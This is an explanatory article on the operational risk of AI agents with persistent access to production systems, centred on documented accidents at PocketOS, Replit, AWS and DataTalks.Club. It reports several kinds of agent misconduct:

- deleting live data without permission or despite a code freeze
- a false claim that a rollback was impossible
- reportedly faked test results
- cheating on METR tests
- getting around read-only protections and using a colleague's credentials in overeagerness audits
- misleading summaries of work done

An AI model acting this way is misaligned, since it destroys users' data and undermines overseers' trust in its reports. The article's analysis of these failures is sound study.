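# AI agents with persistent access to production systems as an operational risk

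## What is an AI agent with persistent access to live systems?

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop and acts through software tools. A language model on its own produces text, such as an answer to a user's question. In an agent, a surrounding program carries out the actions the model requests, such as opening a file or running a command, then returns the result to the model and repeats the process. Companies now connect agents to the systems their business runs on, including customer order databases, cloud server accounts, and payroll and support software. Many of these connections remain in place after the task that required them is finished, and agents have already damaged live systems by accident. Most of the risk arises in ordinary use, when an employee gives a sensible instruction and the agent does something different or does more than it was asked to.

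### One task from instruction to changed setting

Suppose an online shop's checkout page fails at busy hours because the web server cancels any request that takes longer than ten seconds. An engineer opens an agent on her laptop and types, "Raise the checkout timeout to thirty seconds and make sure it works."

The surrounding program, which engineers call the harness or scaffold, combines its general instructions, her request and a list of the available tools into a text and sends it to the model. The model replies with a request, in a fixed format, to list the configuration files on the server. Nothing has happened on the server yet. The harness then opens a connection with the engineer's key, runs the command, adds the list of files to the text and sends the whole text to the model again. The model requests one of the files, which contains two timeouts, one for checkout and one for the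 entire site. It then requests an edit that changes the checkout timeout from 10 to 30, and the harness writes the file. Because the web server reads its settings only when it starts or reloads, the model requests a reload, after which the new limit applies to customers. The model requests a test page, receives a normal response and replies that the job is done. This reply contains no tool request, so the harness ends the loop.

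Three of the agent's five tool calls only read information. The other two, the edit and the reload, were state-changing actions, meaning that they altered data, settings or infrastructure. Both are easy to reverse if someone knows that the old value was ten. Deleting a table of orders that has no backup would be an irreversible action, meaning that nobody could undo it with the tools and data available.

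The model decided which file to open, which of the two timeouts the engineer meant and whether the test page counted as success. Ordinary software did the rest, just as it would have if the engineer had typed the commands. The server confirmed that the key was valid, but it had no way to check whether the model had picked the right line. The same steps would have run just as smoothly if the model had changed the site-wide timeout instead.

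*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on such systems, builds its definition from the same parts. An agent receives a high-level goal from a person, breaks it into sub-tasks, acts by calling tools, observes the results and revises its plan, and continues until it reaches the goal or a stopping condition. The definition also includes human oversight at a frequency "substantially lower than the action frequency", which is the part that matters most for operations. Many harnesses can pause for approval before running a command, but users can also approve whole classes of commands in advance or turn off approval requests.

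### Three senses of persistence

Access is persistent when it outlasts a single request. This can come about in three ways, which are easy to run together.

A standing credential is a password, key or token (a long string that a program presents in place of a password) that stays valid until someone revokes it. If the shop's engineer saved the server key on her laptop in March, any program that can read the file can still use it to log in to the server in November.

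An agent can also keep running unattended. The shop might leave one on overnight to watch the error log and restart the payment service when it hangs. *Crazy Agent Scale* (Wroblewski, 2026) reports on an event where engineers compared methods for this. Clement Pang, who spent six months building a system for running many agents together, described agents that sleep in a loop while they wait for automated tests to finish. To save money, he replaces the loop with a small script that wakes the agent only on a signal. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so a harness has to shorten the working record of a long job, a step known as context compaction. Pang's system avoids this by having a long-running agent "retire" after passing its information to a new one, so the job can continue beyond the life of any one agent.

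The agent also retains memory between sessions. The model itself keeps nothing, so the harness saves notes in a file or database and gives them to the model in the next session. An agent that learned on Monday that the shop's stock import starts at two in the morning can plan a restart for four o'clock on Friday without asking again, but any mistakes in its notes carry over too.

An agent can have persistent access without persistent memory, and the reverse is also possible. A nightly agent can hold a standing credential but begin each run with an empty memory, and a chatbot can remember a user's birthday for years without having access to any systems. Products increasingly combine the two. *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes systems like OpenClaw, an AI assistant for autonomous work, in which the agent has a lasting workspace of files, terminals,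 browsers, logs and permissions, and a stock of reusable procedures.

### Whose permissions, and over what

The agent in the example had no account of its own on the server. It used the engineer's key, which is usual when a person starts an agent on her own machine. The operating system treats the harness like any other program she opens, so unless someone has restricted it, it can read whatever she can, including saved cloud logins, server keys, and database passwords in configuration files. With business software, the user clicks "allow" and the supplier issues a token that lets the agent act in her name, within the limits listed on the consent screen.

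An employer gives an engineer permissions that cover her whole job. She may be able to delete the orders database because somebody occasionally has to, and her employer trusts her not to do so otherwise. If she starts an agent with her credentials to change a timeout, the agent can delete the database too, and the server's log will record its actions under her name. The alternative is to give the agent a separate account that follows the rule of least privilege, under which a user or program gets only the permissions its task needs. Someone then has to work out what those permissions are, and do so again when the task changes.

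How much this matters depends on which systems the key gives access to. A production system is the live system that customers or operations depend on. A staging environment is a copy of it for testing, in the shop's case with invented customers and orders. If an agent ruins staging, the engineers lose an afternoon. But if one key gives access to both, a single word in a server's name may be all that distinguishes a test from a change to the live system. Engineers use the term "blast radius" for the range of systems, data and people that one action or credential can affect. A key to a single web server has a small blast radius, while administrator rights over the shop's cloud account extend to every server and database in it, and quite possibly to the backups.

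Bank regulators call the risk of such losses operational risk. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Definitions and application*, a chapter of the international rules on bank capital, defines it as the risk of a loss "resulting from inadequate or failed internal processes, people and systems" or "from external events". The definition includes legal risk, such as fines and private settlements, but excludes strategic and reputational risk. For the shop, a day's refunds and a penalty over lost customer records would count, but customers' lower opinion of the shop would not. The definition suits agents well because it doesn't require anyone to be at fault or to intend harm, and because a single accident can have several of the listed causes. If a model edits the wrong line using a key that gives it too much access, the model is a failed system and the company's decision to grant that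 access is a failed process.

### From suggesting code to acting alone

Early coding assistants such as GitHub's Copilot, which appeared in 2021, suggested the next few lines of a program, which the programmer could then accept. Chatbots later wrote longer pieces, which people copied and ran themselves. The first agents that called tools directly were fragile. Zhang and colleagues recount that a badly formatted command or a missing result could make the whole job fail. Later systems keep logs, check their own results and recover from failed steps. This recovery is much of what makes long unattended runs practical, because an agent that stops at the first error needs a person present.

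The best-known measure of agents' progress is the time horizon, from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR times skilled professionals on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and runs each agent on the same tasks. It then fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the time a task took a person. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the agent's chance of success on this curve is 50%. In January METR (2026) estimated it at 3.5 minutes for an early version of GPT-4 and 320 minutes (margin of error 170 to 729) for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The horizon had doubled about every 89 days since 2024. These values are approximate because METR corrected a mistake in its calculations in March. By May it was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

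METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November and adds tasks that would take people far longer. Citing a report by The Information, Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is roughly 3.6 months. Results were weaker where success is a matter of judgment. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026).

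METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the time horizon describes how hard a task is, though readers often take it for the length of time an agent can safely work alone. Agents typically finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do. At the 50% horizon, half the attempts fail. A 99% horizon would be more useful to anyone giving an agent access to a live database, but METR does not report one because it would need many more tasks, all of them very short. The tasks are also tidier than real work, since each is self-contained and a program can score the result. Human times for the longest tasks are largely guesses, and in the January set METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. Some models also cheat by exploiting flaws in the test, for instance by extracting hidden code that gives away the expected answer.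 When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how METR treated runs in which the model had done this.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an update from November, estimates that agents inside the company completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without help in October, up from 23% in March, and 35% of tasks of four to eight hours, up from 13%. Agents did much better at monitoring systems than at changing them. They succeeded 79% of the time when they monitored training runs, 35% when they launched them and 25% when they wrote code for the systems that serve models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that work which looks finished can contain mistakes that take people substantial effort to correct. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues from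 similar data that forecasts built on METR's chart badly overstate what agents can do in real work, and that the gap is widening. Naam is probably right that these forecasts are too high. A success rate of one in three on a day's work is hard to reconcile with a 50% success rate on a week's work, unless the two sets of tasks differ greatly, which they do. Neither OpenAI's figures nor METR's support the idea that agents have become reliable enough to work unsupervised.

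By mid-October, more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers were nevertheless running at least four agents at once, and over a tenth were running at least sixteen, according to OpenAI figures reported by the Russian technology site iXBT in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The agents' working time had risen elevenfold, to 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per day, which gives each researcher about 46 hours of agent work to oversee daily.

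Ordinary firms are well behind. The Russian business magazine Инк reports a survey of 501 executives by the consultancy Deloitte, in which about 15% described large-scale, coordinated use of several agents. Another 43% were expanding their use and 42% were testing a few agents. These shares add up to the whole sample, so the survey doesn't show how many firms use no agents. Firms expand first where they consider the risk low and the work repetitive, such as in customer support, software development and IT. Software development and IT teams also tend to have access to production systems.

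Spending data suggest that most of this use still involves a person. Freedom Bunker's *First Jevons Broke, Now The Agents Are Missing* (2026) describes an analysis by economists at Ramp, a corporate card company. They reasoned that if agents were working around the clock, the weekend share of AI use should be growing. They measured use in tokens, the fragments of text that suppliers charge for. Sunday's share of weekly use fell from 9.8% in the last quarter of 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, close to the 6.5% for card payments in general. This is decent evidence against the idea that companies run themselves overnight, but weaker evidence about persistent access. Weekday use by staff may have grown faster than weekend use by agents, which would lower Sunday's share even if more agents ran on Sundays. Persistent access can also exist with little token use, since an agent waiting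 for a signal uses hardly any tokens while it waits and a saved key uses none.

*Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026), a study for the research group Epoch AI, estimates from projected shipments of memory chips that the computing power produced over the next two years could support tens to hundreds of millions of agents on today's most capable models. This is an estimate of capacity, and the study notes that delays in building data centres could hold it back. Neither the chip figures nor the surveys of firms can show how many of those agents would hold credentials to a production system.

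## What happened when agents damaged live systems by accident?

On Friday 24 April 2026, an agent that had come across such a credential deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. The firms use the software for reservations, payments, customer records and vehicle tracking, and some of them cannot operate without it. This is probably the best-documented accident of its kind, because both PocketOS and its hosting company published long accounts. The two companies agree on which command deleted the database but disagree about much of the rest.

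### Nine seconds at PocketOS

*An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, a post on X from 25 April by the founder, Jer Crane, describes a routine job in the company's staging environment. The agent ran inside Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, and used Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's flagship model. It hit a credential mismatch, roughly a key or password that wasn't the one the system expected. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a virtual disk that PocketOS rented from its hosting company, Railway.

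The agent needed a token to delete the volume, and it found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains from the command line, and he didn't know that Railway would accept it for every other operation too. The agent sent a single web request containing the token, the delete operation and the volume's identifier. Railway's server accepted the token and deleted the volume, which held the live customer data. Crane says this took nine seconds.

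Railway's reply, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* by Mahmoud Abdelwahab, confirms this part. It prints the same command and adds that the server treated it like any request from an engineer or a deployment script. Neither Abdelwahab nor Crane explains how an agent working in staging got the identifier of a production volume. The only explanation comes from the agent, which wrote afterwards that it had assumed a "staging volume" would affect only staging and had not checked whether the two environments shared it.

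The backups that PocketOS knew about were deleted with the volume. Railway stored a volume's backups inside the volume and stated in its documentation that wiping the volume deletes them. The newest backup Crane could use was three months old. Restoring it let customers back into the system, but every reservation and new account from those three months was missing. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. The payment company Stripe also kept billing his newest customers, whose accounts were no longer in the database.

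### How much came back, and when

The deletion probably happened on Friday 24 April. Crane wrote on the Saturday that it had happened "yesterday afternoon". The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469*, an entry in a public catalogue of harm involving AI, and Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* both give 24 April. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, a report for ABC News, uses Saturday, the day Crane published his post. Leib also wrongly describes Cursor as a Railway product, which makes the report a less reliable source for the date.

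By the time of Crane's post, thirty hours after the deletion, customers were working again with old data, but the last three months of data were still missing. Reports of a thirty-hour outage seem to come from misreading that interval as the length of the outage. *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-written summary for the OECD's incident monitor, gives the thirty-hour outage figure together with "significant data loss".

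Railway recovered those months of data later that weekend, on Sunday according to Leib. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reproduces a message from Crane, dated Monday 27 April, announcing that Railway has recovered the data. The two dates may refer to the same message in different time zones. PocketOS therefore went without its current data for about two days. Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, both told Leib that the restoration took 30 minutes, counting from when the two men got in touch. Crane's statements about when they got in touch are hard to reconcile. In his post, he wrote that he alerted Cooper publicly within ten minutes of the deletion, and that Cooper replied that such a thing should not be possible. He later said that Cooper had stepped in quickly "the moment he found out".

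All of the data appears to have been recovered. Abdelwahab writes that the customer has "all their data", and Tom's Hardware says more cautiously that it was recovered "apparently in full". The evidence comes from Railway and from a customer who had by then agreed to work with it on improvements. It is still fairly good evidence, since Crane had spent the weekend attacking Railway in public and had every reason to object if records were missing. The OECD summary describes the situation on Saturday accurately enough but describes the final outcome badly.

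Railway could recover the data because it kept a second set of backups off site, in case of fire or hardware failure. According to Abdelwahab, the delete command also made the backups look unavailable in the customer's dashboard. Crane therefore had no way to restore the data himself and didn't know that Railway had one. For more than a day, Railway couldn't tell him whether recovery was possible.

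### Who was at fault?

Crane blamed Cursor and Railway and postponed the question of the model's role. Baba Aissa (2026), in *C'est entièrement la faute de ce type* for the French site Numerama, reports that people online mostly blamed Crane. Cooper said in a statement to ABC News that a customer's "rogue" AI had used a token with full permissions to call an outdated part of Railway's interface. When Railway announced the recovery, Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic.

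Crane wrote that Railway's tokens could not be limited by operation, environment or resource, so each was in effect a master key. Abdelwahab replied that Railway offered tokens for a whole account, one workspace or one project, down to a single environment, as well as a separate login scheme with finer permissions for outside apps. PocketOS had an account-wide token, and he concedes that Railway's own sign-up steps made that kind the easiest to create. Railway is right that narrower tokens existed. But the three kinds differ in how much of the account they give access to, and Abdelwahab mentions none that would let its holder only change domains. If the domains belonged to the live system, as they presumably did, a token limited to that system could still have deleted its disk.

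Nobody disputes that Railway waited 48 hours before erasing a volume that a customer deleted through its website, but acted at once on a deletion request sent by a program. Railway had designed this protection against hasty deletion for people using the website, so it did not cover the agent's request. A reply to sungkhum in *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, a thread on Railway's user forum, confirms that the delay had applied to the website for some time and that Railway extended it to requests from programs only after the accident.

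Crane's case against Cursor is harder to judge. Cursor advertised guardrails that can stop commands which might destroy a production environment, and it recommended human approval for privileged operations. Both Cursor and PocketOS had also given the agent written rules against destructive actions. Crane lists earlier accidents with Cursor. After one in December 2025, he writes, a Cursor employee acknowledged a critical bug in a mode meant to keep the agent from changing anything. He doesn't say whether his own copy of Cursor was set to ask before running commands. If he had turned that setting off, his case is much weaker.

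The commenters have a point that a company with five-year customers should keep a recent backup outside its hosting provider, and Crane gives his readers the same advice. But he had left on disk a key he thought was harmless, which is a much easier mistake to make than handing the agent a key to production. A 48-hour delay would have reduced the deletion to an inconvenience whatever the model did. A domain-only token would have prevented it, and so would a model that stopped to ask about the mismatch. Calling the incident a permissions problem leaves out the model's behavior. Crane told ABC News that he was still "extremely bullish" on AI and had thought he was protected.

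### Replit and the code freeze

Nine months earlier, Jason Lemkin, a software investor who founded the business community SaaStr, had spent nine days building an app with the agent of Replit, which offers programming tools and hosting in the browser. The app, built entirely on Replit, was a front end for a database of business contacts, according to an article reproduced in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*. Lemkin then told the agent to freeze the code, but when he came back, the records were gone. According to Fortune (2025), the lost data covered more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

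It is uncertain what problem the agent encountered before it deleted the data. The agent later said it had received empty results from database queries, "panicked" and run commands without permission. How it had access to the live data is much clearer. According to Heise's *Artificial intelligence*, Replit at that time used one database for previews, testing and production, so an agent developing the app was also connected to the live data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, acknowledged this in a post reproduced by SFist (2025), writing that the agent "in development" had deleted production data and that this should never be possible.

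The freeze seems to have existed only as an instruction in the conversation, which Lemkin had no way to enforce. After the accident, Masad told users that Replit was working on a mode that would let them plan with the agent without risk to their code, so Lemkin did not have that option.

The agent then falsely told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns an app to an earlier saved state, would not work. The Stack pointed out that Replit's beginner documentation described a rollback that covered database changes as well as code. Lemkin tried it anyway and got his data back. In a post quoted by NDTV, Masad offered a refund and promised to investigate what had happened.

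The lasting damage was modest. Heise reports that Lemkin later said the app was a demonstration, though its data was real, and counted about 100 hours of lost work. Most of the story comes from posts he wrote as it happened, and Masad's reply corroborates the central fact. The AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page adds that the agent reportedly also produced fake data and invented test results.

### What a confession is worth

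Reporters eagerly quoted both agents' apologies. Replit's agent called the deletion a "catastrophic failure" on its part. The PocketOS agent listed the rules it had been given and wrote that it had violated every one. Crane presented this admission as the agent "on the record, in writing".

These statements are weak evidence of cause. When someone asks an agent why it did something, the model reads the record of the job, followed by the question, and writes a reply that fits. The record shows which command the agent issued, but the agent has no dependable way to look up what led it to issue that command. Models also tend to agree with an upset user. Gizmodo's *Claude-Powered Agent Apparently Deletes Company Database, Debases Itself Further in Confession* makes this point about PocketOS, noting that agents run on the same obsequious models as consumer chatbots.

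Tom's Hardware quotes Lemkin's leading question to the agent: "So you deleted our entire database without permission during a code and action freeze?" The agent agreed and listed its violations. It also said it had destroyed "months of work in seconds", although the app was nine days old, and it was wrong about the rollback. An investigator who accepts the agent's claim that it panicked has to explain why that claim is more reliable than the ones it got wrong.

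The PocketOS agent confessed to breaking a rule that, read literally, didn't cover what it had done. The rule it quoted forbids destructive commands in git, a program that tracks versions of code, but the agent had deleted a disk through a hosting company's interface. A sensible person would see that the spirit of the rule applies, and perhaps the model should have too. Still, the confession looks more like eagerness to accept blame than a diagnosis.

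An engineer can still use an agent's confession to decide what to check, such as whether staging and production shared a volume. Better evidence would be the time-stamped log of tool calls, the text the model wrote before the deletion and the exact instructions in its context at the time. An engineer could also run the same model in a copy of the situation fifty times and count how often it deletes the disk. Lemkin drew a similar lesson, telling Fortune that he would no longer take the agent's word even that the deletion had happened, and would have challenged the claim.

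### Kiro and a dispute over one role

The Financial Times, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that in December 2025 engineers at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, let the company's own coding agent, Kiro, change a system that customers use to examine their costs. Kiro chose to delete the environment and recreate it, which caused a 13-hour interruption.

Amazon objected to the story in February 2026. It agreed that there had been an interruption, but said it affected only AWS Cost Explorer in a single region, not computing, storage or databases. It attributed the interruption to user error, saying an engineer had been using a misconfigured role (a named set of permissions in AWS) that allowed more than it should have. By default, Kiro requests authorisation before it acts. Amazon considered the involvement of AI a coincidence, because the same thing could have happened with any developer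 tool or with a person typing commands.

These accounts conflict less than the tone of the exchange suggests. Amazon's point about the role explains why AWS allowed the deletion, but the newspaper's sources said it was Kiro that chose to delete a live environment in order to change it. Amazon is surely right that a person with the same role could have done the same damage, but an experienced engineer who knew that customers were using the system would probably have looked for a less destructive way to make the change.

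Each version comes from only one side. The newspaper's sources were anonymous, and Amazon sells Kiro to other companies, so it has a reason to prefer an explanation based on permissions. A list of the commands Kiro ran and who approved them would resolve most of the disagreement.

Amazon's online shop had a series of outages in March 2026, and the Financial Times again reported a link to AI, this time to changes that engineers had made with AI assistance. Amazon replied that AI tools were involved in only one of the incidents, in which an engineer followed wrong advice that an agent had taken from an outdated internal wiki. If Amazon is right, no agent acted on the retail systems. An engineer followed bad advice using their own permissions, as they might have done after reading the wiki page themselves. The outages therefore provide little evidence about agents with access to production,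 although Amazon did tighten its rules for changes afterwards. The phrase "AI-related outage" is loose enough to cover both an agent that deletes an environment and an engineer who gets a bad answer.

### Two and a half years of course records

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, an online community with free courses in data engineering and machine learning. In early 2026 he used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to move a second website to AWS, and lost two and a half years of course records, including students' homework and projects. In his published account, the source for this story, he criticizes himself more than the agent.

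Grigorev managed his servers with Terraform, a program that creates and removes cloud resources to match a written description. Terraform records what it has built in a state file. Grigorev had recently changed computers, and the state file was still on the old one. When the agent ran Terraform on the new machine, the program found no record of the existing servers and began to build duplicates. Grigorev noticed, stopped it and asked the agent to remove the duplicates.

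Grigorev then copied the old state file across. The agent replaced the new one with it, so Terraform's list now described the live course platform. The agent then proposed having Terraform destroy everything on the list, reasoning that this was a cleaner way to remove things Terraform had made. That would have been true for the duplicates. Grigorev thought the proposal sounded logical and let the agent proceed. Terraform removed the servers, network and database that the courses depended on, and the automatic backups disappeared too.

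He paid for a higher level of support from AWS, whose staff found a copy of the database that he could not see from his own account. They restored it about a day later.

The agent did roughly what Grigorev had asked, with permissions he had knowingly given it, and he saw the decisive step before it happened. It had earlier advised him to keep the two websites' infrastructure separate, but he combined them to save a few dollars a month. The human check failed because the plan looked reasonable to Grigorev, who had lost track of which list Terraform was reading.

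A similar report from July 2026 described a deletion involving Claude Opus 5 and Supabase, a database hosting company. In October, Tom's Hardware reported that an agent had deleted a television edit. If the July report is accurate, these accidents have continued with newer models than those PocketOS and Grigorev were using, though one case is not enough to tell whether they have become rarer.

### The steps the cases share

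In all four cases where an agent deleted something, it was doing ordinary work for someone who wanted the system to keep running. In most of them, the agent then ran into a problem. The PocketOS agent hit a credential mismatch, Grigorev's Terraform was missing its record of the infrastructure it managed, and Lemkin's agent received empty query results, if its own explanation is accurate. It is less clear what Kiro ran into.

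In each case, the agent then removed something. This is often good practice in a test environment, where engineers routinely delete a broken copy and build a new one instead of diagnosing the fault. Each of these agents used a method on the live system that would have been quick and harmless on a copy. Abdelwahab similarly observes of PocketOS that people know "production" and "staging" mean different things even where the software treats them alike, but an agent may not.

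Every system involved accepted the command because the agent had valid permission, but the agents got that permission in different ways. At PocketOS, the agent found a forgotten token. Replit had connected its agent to live data by design, and Grigorev had granted access deliberately. At AWS, according to Amazon, someone had misconfigured a role. A company that had closed only one of these routes would still have been exposed to the other three. Instructions did not prevent the deletions either. Lemkin's freeze and the rules at PocketOS were both in force at the time.

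People, not the agents, repaired the damage. Vanlightly, a software engineer who writes about the aftermath of AI failures, notes that Lemkin recovered his data only because he ignored the agent's claim that it was permanently lost. PocketOS's and Grigorev's data survived in copies that the agent's credentials could not reach, and neither owner knew about those copies until the hosting company found them.

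## How do these failures differ from software bugs, chatbot errors and human slips?

An engineer with the same permissions could have caused every one of these accidents, and engineers have caused very similar ones. This raises the question of whether agents bring a new kind of risk or are another cause of familiar accidents such as deleted databases.

Syed and colleagues give five reasons why agents differ from earlier machine-learning systems. Agents act over many steps, so errors compound. Their tools connect them to outside systems, and people check on them only occasionally. Groups of agents behave in ways nobody can predict from each agent alone. Agents also meet situations their designers did not anticipate. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (Zheng, Tan and Lin, 2026) goes further, stating that the way an agent works brings operational risks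 "not present in traditional software".

Much of this list also fits traditional software. A nightly billing script runs many steps, connects to outside systems and works unsupervised. Trading programs interacted unpredictably long before language models existed. But when a billing script meets a situation its author did not foresee, it can only stop or carry on regardless.

Government agencies take a middle position. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six agencies issued jointly, treats AI security as part of cyber security but gives agents their own list of risks, including behaviour and accountability. CISA (2026), the American cyber security agency, calls some of these risks new, but one of its examples, a program gaining more privileges than it should have, is a long-standing problem in computing.

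### Five actors compared

The table compares an agent with four other actors that can damage a live system, directly or through somebody else. A script is a fixed list of commands, such as a nightly backup. A conventional automated controller keeps measuring something and responds according to a fixed rule, as a thermostat does. The entries describe typical cases.

| | Ordinary script | Automated controller | Chatbot | Human operator | Agent |
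|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the action? | Its author, in advance | Its designer, through a fixed rule | The person who reads the answer | The operator | The model, one step at a time |
| Can an investigator reproduce the failure? | Usually, with the same data and settings | Usually, with the same measurements | Sometimes, but answers vary | Hardly ever | Sometimes, but the whole course of action can vary |
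| Can it find an unplanned route to its goal? | No | No | It can only suggest one | Yes | Yes |
| How fast does it act? | In fractions of a second | At the pace its designer set, often fractions of a second | Only when a person acts | Seconds to minutes per command | Usually seconds per command, without breaks |
| How far can others trust its own report? | Its log is reliable about the events its author chose to record | Its log is reliable about the measurements and responses it records | The answer may be wrong, and so may the explanation | Memory and motives can distort it, but colleagues can ask questions | The log of tool calls is reliable, the written summary less so |
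| Who answers for the damage? | The author and whoever runs it | The manufacturer and the operator | The person who acted, and the company that offers the chatbot | The operator and the employer | Probably the company that uses it, though user, employer and suppliers may blame one another |

### Written paths and composed ones

When a script fails, it is following steps that somebody wrote, even if that person never imagined the result. GitLab's *2020-10-24* (2020), an incident record from a company that hosts software projects, describes such a failure. GitLab had switched on a job that automatically rebuilt its database indexes, the lookup tables that speed up searches. Rebuilding one index changed the statistics that the database uses to plan searches, which made searches much less efficient and took the website down for just over an hour. GitLab's staff refreshed the statistics by hand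 and switched the job off, so it could not cause the same failure again.

A controller has a little more freedom, because its next action depends on what it measures. If a thermostat's sensor sits in a draught, the thermostat will heat the house all night. It will not shut the window or look for another sensor, because its designer gave it one action and one rule for using it. Engineers can therefore predict much of what a controller might do wrong. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) notes that the US nuclear regulator models thousands of ways a reactor might fail. The aviation regulator requires flight-critical software to be deterministic, so that the same inputs always produce the same response.

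Nobody can list in advance every action that an agent with a command line might take. The model composes each action as it goes, from anything the operating system will accept, and it follows instructions written in ordinary language. Zheng and colleagues describe a user who asks OpenClaw to organise and archive old emails. The agent classes many of them as expired and deletes them without asking. No programmer wrote a rule that organising includes deleting, so there is no faulty line of code to correct.

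A chatbot could misread the request in the same way, but it would produce a list of emails to delete, and the user could notice her mortgage offer among them. A chatbot's error takes effect only when a person acts on it, as happened at Amazon in March, when an engineer followed wrong advice from an AI tool. An agent carries out the mistaken action itself. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *When Autonomous AI Tests the Limits of Oversight* quotes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who said that with chatbots "the human is in the loop", whereas agents can work on a problem for hours or days.

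How much an agent differs from a chatbot depends on its settings. An agent that asks before every command is much like a chatbot whose user copies and runs its suggestions. Even then, the user has to understand what they are approving, and Grigorev did not when he let his agent destroy the course platform.

### Running the failure again

When a program fails, an engineer normally tries to make it fail again, changes something and checks that the failure has gone. This is harder with agents because a model usually picks each fragment of text partly at random. The harness feeds every result back to the model, so a different word early on can lead to a different series of commands. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) examines three sources of variation between runs: this randomness, ambiguous instructions and changes in the agent's plan.

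Turning down a model's randomness does not make its results fully consistent. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on general assistance tasks and simulated customer service, running each task five times. They set the temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is, to zero where a model allowed it, but results still varied. One cause is tiny rounding differences in the calculations, which can depend on what else the supplier's servers are processing at the time. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), an agent using one of Anthropic's Sonnet models solved 24 tasks at least once in five attempts, but only 12 of them every time.

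A clean rerun is weak evidence that an agent's problem has gone. If an agent has a 5% chance of doing something destructive in each run, and the runs are independent, there is about a 36% chance (0.95^20) that twenty test runs all go well. An engineer would need 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once.

Ordinary software also has faults that come and go, often because of timing. People are harder to test than agents, since nobody can recreate the exact conditions in which a tired engineer made a mistake.

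### Getting round an obstacle

When a script tries to write to a read-only file, the operating system returns an error and the script either stops or moves on to its next line. An agent receives the same error as text, and the model then generates whatever action seems likely to get the task done.

In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) tested three recent models: Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro. They cut 100 real coding sessions off partway and used another model to continue each one by supplying the user's messages and the computer's responses. In one scenario, the file that the agent had to edit was read-only. Depending on the model, agents got around the protection in 87 to 94 of the 100 sessions. The obvious method was to change the file's permissions. When simpler methods failed, a DeepSeek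 agent copied the contents into a new file and deleted the original. In one session, Kimi K3 tried six methods.

These numbers look worse than they are, because a read-only error can mean either that somebody protected the file on purpose or that a permission is wrong, and plenty of engineers would have changed the permission too. When Lim and Neo added a written rule against changing read-only files, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped doing so entirely, though Kimi K3 still got round the protection in 13 sessions. In another scenario, the agent's own login failed and a colleague's was nearby. Agents used the colleague's in only 1 to 6 sessions out of 100, although in some sessions they never came across it. On average, overreach was mild. The agents did not seek out chances to overreach, but they tended to treat an obstacle as a fault to repair unless somebody had told them otherwise.

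This tendency to continue after errors is hard to separate from what makes agents useful. Companies replace scripts with agents partly so that work doesn't stop at every error.

### Speed, reports and blame

An agent's speed is closer to a script's than a person's. It often makes a decision in seconds that would take an engineer minutes, and it goes straight on to the next one unless something makes it ask.

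A script's log contains only the lines its author programmed, whereas an agent composes its own account of its work, which can mislead both during the work and in a confession afterwards. In one of Lim and Neo's sessions, the agent described removing a file's protection as a routine repair, so a user reading along would have read that the file was being fixed.

An agent's account can also be true but leave out what matters. *SNARE* (2026) gives an example in which four combinations of agent and model carried out a harmless data migration and all four copied live credentials into files where they did not belong. A report of "Migration complete" would have been accurate but would not have revealed the exposed credentials. Asking the agent how confident it is helps somewhat. Rabanser and colleagues had agents rate their confidence after each task and found that recent models' ratings match their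 overall success rates better than older models' did. On the general assistance tasks, however, the ratings had become no better at distinguishing an agent's failures from its successes.

Responsibility for an agent's failures is less settled. Syed and colleagues warn of cases in which an agent does harm and nobody can identify who is liable. This legal gap may be small. Rabanser and colleagues cite a report on a British Columbia tribunal ruling, which confirmed that companies remain liable for the information their chatbots give. A company would presumably be at least as responsible for what its agent deletes, although a ruling about information does not settle the question.

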